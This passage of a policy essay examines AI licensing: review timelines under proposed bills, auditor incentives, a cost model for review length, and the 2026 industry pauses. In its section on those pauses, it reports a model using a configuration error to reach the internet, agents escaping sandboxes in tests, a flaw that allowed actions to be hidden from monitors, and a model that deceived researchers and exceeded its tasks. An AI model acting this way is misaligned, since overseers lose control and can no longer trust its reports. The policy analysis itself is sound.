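| Anthropic's draft | The developer, and an evaluator at its next periodic review | Depends on the review schedule | A federal judge, if catastrophe is imminent |

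Under mandatory vetting, the January assessment would not be enough. If reviewers received the finished model on 1 March and took 30 days, they could decide by 31 March and the release would go ahead on time. A 90-day review would delay the release by 59 days, to 30 May. A reviewer who had followed the training could probably finish sooner.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to publish its own risk assessments of the model by 1 April. The verifier's next regular report would be due by 15 July, 105 days after the release, which is longer than two typical leads. But the verifier would have to report sooner if new capabilities invalidated its January conclusion. If it decided on 10 March that they had, its supplemental report would be due by 17 March. The developer would then have until 24 March to respond, and the verifier until 31 March to judge the response. The developer's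 account to the Commerce Department would be due on 7 April, six days after the model could have been released.

None of those steps would block the release. If the verifier instead found an imminent catastrophic risk on 10 March, it would have to tell the Secretary by 13 March, and the Secretary could suspend the model that day. If the verifier thought the safeguards were inadequate but couldn't show that a catastrophe was imminent, the developer could release the model over the verifier's objection.

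The verifier might also learn about the model too late. The seven-day deadline starts when the verifier reaches its conclusion, not when the developer finishes training. The verifier can ask for any information it reasonably needs, but the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to announce that a much stronger model exists. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment if it knew about the model, and it might find out from the developer's summaries of risks from internal use, which are normally due only every three months.

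Anthropic's draft would leave a similar gap before the next periodic review. If an evaluator found an imminent risk on 10 March, the Commerce Department would hear by 13 March and could go to court. The release would go ahead unless a judge blocked it before 1 April.

A small change to the FRONTIER Act would solve most of this problem. Developers could notify the verifier as soon as a model crossed a capability threshold, and wait to release it until the verifier confirmed that the last assessment still applied. The verifier would already know the company, so a 14-day limit might be realistic for most models. In the example, the developer would still release on 1 April if the verifier was satisfied.

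### Can auditors judge the companies that pay them?

A verifier that loses a large client could lose much of its income, so it has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be. Boeing's employees felt similar pressure when they certified aircraft for the FAA. Rules against paying for a favourable result help only a little, because a developer can still hire someone else next time. The FRONTIER Act includes such a rule for the yearly compliance audit, but leaves the detailed rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department.

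Fathom's bill requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it has approved fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation. A verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, which gives verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find.

The threat of losing its licence would have less force on a verifier in a small market. If only two organisations could verify developers, revoking one licence would leave every developer dependent on the other. Injured people could rarely sue a verifier either, since the bill grants immunity except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. It would be better for the Commerce Department to assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund. Developers would still finance the fund, but they could no longer choose the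 most agreeable verifier.

### A careful company with a dangerous model

Sexton objects that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a particular model should reach the public. This is the bill's most important weakness. Even an excellent framework only lowers the chance of a bad release, because a model may have skills that neither the company nor its verifier thought to test.

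The bill's supporters can point out that supplemental reports would make verifiers respond to new capabilities between regular assessments, and can reasonably argue that a full review of every release would waste time on minor updates. Neither point justifies releasing an unusually capable new model to the public before the verifier has examined it. The 14-day confirmation described above would apply only to such models and would not change the rest of the bill's timetable.

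### Would licensing protect the biggest developers?

Large companies can bear compliance costs more easily than small ones. A developer with 5,000 staff can assign 50 of them to work with auditors, but a company with 60 staff can't. If the rules delay everyone equally, an established company also earns money from its existing models while a new competitor waits to sell its first.

The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this by using verifiers only for the very largest companies. Jayapal's proposal does less to help newcomers, since even a small AI company would need a charter, although her limits on what AI companies can own are meant to weaken the largest firms.

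The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act create the opposite problem, because a company that trained a very dangerous model for $2 billion would not need a verifier. The emergency powers would still apply if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Training is likely to get cheaper as methods improve, but the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. Letting officials lower the thresholds, or cover a smaller developer whose model showed dangerous skills in tests, would address the danger without burdening every start-up.

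### Limits that nobody tightens

Provisional permission can become permanent without the proof that was meant to justify it, as happened with some cancer drugs given accelerated approval. An AI regulator would be tempted to allow the same thing once millions of people were using a model and had seen nothing go wrong.

An expiry date would spare the regulator the difficult decision to withdraw a model, since the developer would automatically lose permission unless it produced the promised evidence. The developer could hardly claim to be surprised, because it would have known the date from the beginning. But the regulator would still need enough staff to review the evidence on time. Otherwise it would either renew the permission without reviewing the evidence or shut down a model because of its own backlog.

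Expiry can't work once a developer has published a model's weights, so a provisional licence should prohibit publication until the developer has supplied all the evidence.

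## Whether delay is a cost of licensing or its purpose

Expedited reviews, provisional licences and developer licences all rest on the assumption that a regulator should decide as quickly as it safely can, and that a 90-day review of a safe model wastes time. Some supporters of AI regulation disagree. They think AI is advancing too fast, and they would welcome the delay even if the reviewers found nothing wrong, because it would give society more time to prepare.

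### What people lose by waiting

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a personal reason to dislike delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, slowing the whole field by a year would mean many more people die of those diseases.

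Delaying a single release for review does much less harm, because customers can keep using the older model and miss only the newer one's improvements while they wait. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on one test of AI agents, at less than a third of the cost. Most customers could wait six weeks for an improvement of that size without much harm.

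Some customers would lose more from a delay. A model that is good at breaking into computers can also help a hospital find weaknesses in its own network, and while the hospital waits, criminals may get similar help from a stolen or foreign model. Sexton's proposal to give defenders of critical infrastructure first access would avoid most of this harm, so the harm is a better argument for staged release than against review.

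Delay could also help rivals abroad. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei argues that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He would combine a slowdown with limits on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft. A release review would mainly delay American companies' sales, since they could keep training new models while they waited. Slowing the training itself would put more of their technical lead at risk.

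### Two studies of the cost of caution

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organisation, tried to measure how much harm caution about self-driving cars would do. They compared allowing sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Their 500 scenarios varied factors such as how quickly people bought the cars and how quickly the cars improved.

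RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this example, or about 26,000 for each year of delay. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every scenario. It also saved more in the short term in "nearly all conditions", according to the report as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*.

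The result is fairly predictable, because a car that is safer than the driver it replaces saves lives from its first day. Waiting can save more lives only if early cars hold back later ones. Kalra acknowledged that a bad crash could have this effect by provoking a backlash that stops the industry. Cruise's suspension in 2023 partly supports this concern, although Waymo kept growing afterwards. Kalra thought the best policy was probably somewhere between early release and waiting. Her husband ran a self-driving company at the time, which RAND disclosed, and the full report was peer-reviewed.

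RAND's model also assumes that the cars are 10% safer. That is the fact a regulator most needs to establish, but the researchers say there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. The comparison is even harder for AI because a new frontier model may create a danger that did not exist before, whereas a robotaxi replaces a human driver whose crash rate is known.

The economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about drugs in 1973. A 1962 law had added a requirement that companies prove a new drug was effective as well as safe. Peltzman estimated from the pattern before 1962 that about 40 new drugs a year would have appeared without the law, compared with the actual number of about 16. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was like a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

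Critics doubted that the law caused the whole decline. New drugs also became rarer in Britain, which had lighter rules, though the fall there was less steep. Peltzman also inferred drugs' quality largely from their sales. Sales are a poor guide if doctors can't tell which drugs work, and that problem was the main reason for the law.

Peltzman's study is still a useful warning, because the loss he measured came mostly from drugs that never reached the market and only partly from the length of each review. An AI licence could similarly lead a small developer to abandon a model that would have passed. A regulator that published only its review times would not count such models.

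### The case for a brake

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the results. It says society "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

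In their open letter, frontier lab employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing "automated AI development". They don't yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a blog post that reprints the letter, thezvi argues that so many senior people could sign because the request is modest. According to an early count quoted in the post, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed. The letter is therefore good evidence that many leading researchers are worried, but not that most employees are.

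Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, thinks the letter is too soft. He says that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. He also doubts that the security measures and oversight the letter mentions could contain machines that improve themselves. If he is right, delay would help only if people used the time to find something better.

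In his September essay, Amodei goes further than the letter and says AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

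This argument is better than a general preference for caution because it gives a purpose for the extra time. Any proposed delay can then be judged by how companies would use it. A year in which they moved their best researchers to safety would be worth much more than a year in which they did the same work and released it later.

Some advocates want the law to slow AI development. An opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, calls for a federal licence that would require independent tests before deployment and let the government pause training. A pause would override the developer's contracts. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, so stopping would be very expensive. The article also quotes Anthropic's draft prospectus, which describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence"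 of launches as "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

The article says licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. The nuclear example is weaker than the other two, because American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades after the 1970s. High costs and weak demand were major reasons, but slow licensing added to the costs.

Others want to go further than licensing. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

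### Review without slowing down

Many supporters of mandatory review do not see delay as its purpose. Sexton, for example, writes, "The goal is not to slow AI development," and wants the process to be light enough that responsible companies can still compete. Sexton treats the time spent reviewing safe models as an unwanted side effect of catching dangerous ones.

President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Republicans in Congress have largely followed him, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump responded to the September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Yet his administration delayed GPT-5.6 by two weeks for a security review, so he evidently accepts some delay when officials see a specific danger.

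### How long should a review last?

A simple model helps separate these positions. Suppose releasing an AI model produces a benefit of *b* for each day the public has it. The model may also have a hidden flaw with an expected harm of 200*b*, which is the chance that the flaw exists multiplied by the damage it would do. A review of *R* days finds the flaw with probability 1 − exp(−*R*/20), so most of the chance of finding it comes in the first few weeks. If reviewers find the flaw, the developer fixes it and it does no harm.

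The total cost of a review is the benefit lost by waiting plus the harm that reviewers fail to prevent:

cost = *bR* + 200*b* × exp(−*R*/20)

Another day of review is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than *b* of harm. The harm that each extra day prevents falls to *b* when *R* = 20 ln(10), or about 46 days.

If the expected harm is only 20*b*, even the first day of review prevents slightly less harm than the benefit lost by waiting, so the best length for the review is zero days.

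If the harm is again 200*b* but each day of delay is itself worth 0.5*b* to society, perhaps because safety researchers use the time well, the net loss from waiting halves and the best review lasts about 60 days. If a day of delay is worth *b* or more, waiting causes no net loss and no finite review length is best, so the regulator should keep the model off the market until something changes.

The table gives the total cost in units of *b* for each set of assumptions.

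| Review | Chance of finding the flaw | Harm of 200*b* | Harm of 20*b* | Harm of 200*b*, delay worth 0.5*b* a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| 14 days | 50% | 113 | 24 | 106 |
| 30 days | 78% | 75 | 34 | 60 |
| 46 days | 90% | 66 | 48 | 43 |
| 60 days | 95% | 70 | 61 | 40 |
| 90 days | 99% | 92 | 90 | 47 |

The parties disagree about how much harm to expect from a hidden flaw and how much society benefits from delay itself. Sexton expects a lot of harm and puts the value of delay at about zero. Amodei thinks both the expected harm and the value of delay are substantial. Somebody who wants an immediate pause in effect values delay at more than *b*, so no improvement in testing would persuade them to shorten the review. Trump seems to expect fairly little harm from hidden flaws in most models and to give delay a negative value, because he thinks it helps China.

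If the expected harm is large, having a review matters more than its exact length. The total loss is 200*b* with no review, 75*b* with a 30-day review, and 66*b* with the best review, which lasts 46 days. Better testing also reduces the conflict between speed and safety. If reviewers worked twice as fast, the best review would take 30 days and the total loss would fall to 40*b*.

The model assumes that a long enough review would find any flaw, which is too generous. If tests could reveal only 60% of the expected harm, the best review would be shorter, at about 36 days, because each extra day of testing would reveal less. But 80*b* of expected harm would remain however long the reviewers worked. The regulator would have to decide whether the AI model was worth releasing at all, and more weeks of the same tests wouldn't help.

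We should also be careful about what counts towards *b*. A developer that loses first place to an American rival during a review may lose a lot of money, but much of it goes to the rival. The public loses only the benefits of having the better model sooner. A developer therefore tends to overstate how much delay harms society, even if it is honest about its own losses.

### What happens inside the company during a review

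A licence that covers only release is a poor way to slow AI development. While regulators examine a finished model, the developer can train the next one and let its staff use the finished model in their research. The licence therefore delays public access to each model without necessarily slowing development.

Suppose a developer finishes a flagship model every 75 days, the time between OpenAI's two Astra releases, and immediately starts using each one internally. With a 30-day review, its staff have a newer model than the public has 40% of the time. With a 90-day review, they are always at least one model ahead, and two ahead 20% of the time.

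This gap matters more once models can speed up AI research. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to accelerate AI development. If a review keeps such a model from the public but not from the developer's researchers, it delays the benefits while the process that worries the letter's signatories continues. The review might speed that process up slightly, because chips that would have served customers could run research instead.

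However, a late release delays revenue, and a company with less money may buy fewer chips. A developer that expects a strict review also has more reason to spend time on safety during training. These effects could matter over several years, but they are too indirect to give anyone a predictable extra year or two.

Delay under a release licence can have some value in itself, mostly because it slows the spread of dangerous skills that the public could misuse. A criminal can't use a model that only the developer's staff can reach, unless someone steals it or it acts on its own. Software companies can also use the review period to repair weaknesses the model has found, which makes the delay useful even if training never slows. Delay protects much less against a loss of control inside the developer.

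### What the 2026 pauses slowed

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement in the industry that AI might soon have to slow down but that no company could risk doing so alone. OpenAI and Anthropic then tried several limited pauses that year. The effect of a pause depended heavily on which work the company stopped.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What it still released |
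|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | GPT-6.1 Terra, then GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | From 30 November, with no fixed end | None of the models covered |

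OpenAI's autumn pause followed a September incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and stopped running its frontier models internally. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments during the pause. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed work.

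Eleven days were enough for OpenAI to make useful repairs, but not for outsiders to confirm them all. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

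Customers would hardly have noticed the pause. Counting back from 1 October, it began on 20 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days later and GPT-6.1 Sol a week after that. The pause slowed development but not the public's access to new models, whereas a release gate can delay access while development continues at the same pace.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to what a licensing authority would do. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The public waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra, depending on the planned launch date. Such a short delay was worthwhile if the tests prevented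 serious harm.

It is harder to tell whether the replacement is safer. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's "critical" risk level for cybersecurity and that the company expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. These measures address misuse by customers and are weaker evidence that the model itself stays within its instructions, the concern that led to its predecessor's cancellation. The case shows that tests before release can find a fault serious enough to justify stopping a release, but OpenAI ran the tests and could have disregarded the results.

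Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary that includes a summary of Amodei's November essay, says Anthropic's delay was meant to improve the next model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. No particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will not release new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. According to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, the company has also delayed the internal use of one frontier model, moved some staff to safety work, and plans to move another 100.

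Delay may have only a tiny effect on the pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that delaying pretraining by six weeks would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. This is plausible because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and can apply what they learn to the postponed run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even five times the estimate would be much less than six weeks.

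Other companies also kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. By early December, Anthropic's release pause had lasted only a few days, too short to tell whether competitors would also pause or would take Anthropic's customers.

### A brake on internal use

Amodei's November essay proposes a law aimed more directly at the pace of research. It would bar a developer for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself that exempts safety work. In principle, customers could use the new model before the developer's own capability researchers could.

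Lifland's estimates suggest that this would slow development more than a delay in pretraining does:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for each model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from a model with very wide uncertainty, so they are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. Even the longer wait adds far less time than the extra year or two Amodei wanted in September, unless the agency extends it substantially. Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that getting the risk very low would take many years.

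Such a long pause would use up any American lead, so it depends on China's cooperation. The article on Common Dreams argues that the two countries could verify an agreement, because a few factories make the most advanced chips and frontier training needs enormous data centres. But Trump agreed only to a channel for reporting AI incidents, and said of cooperation, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." China's government was no more receptive. The state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development".

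A domestic law would also be harder to enforce inside a company than at the point of release, because outsiders can see when a model goes on sale but can't easily tell which model a researcher used to write some code. To address this, Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to do this. thezvi supports the idea in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but says the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

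Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training and internal use that present an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that this makes the regulator a single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker. The concern is reasonable after the unexplained suspension of Fable 5. But without some power over internal use, a regulator trying to slow AI research could only delay the public's access to the results.
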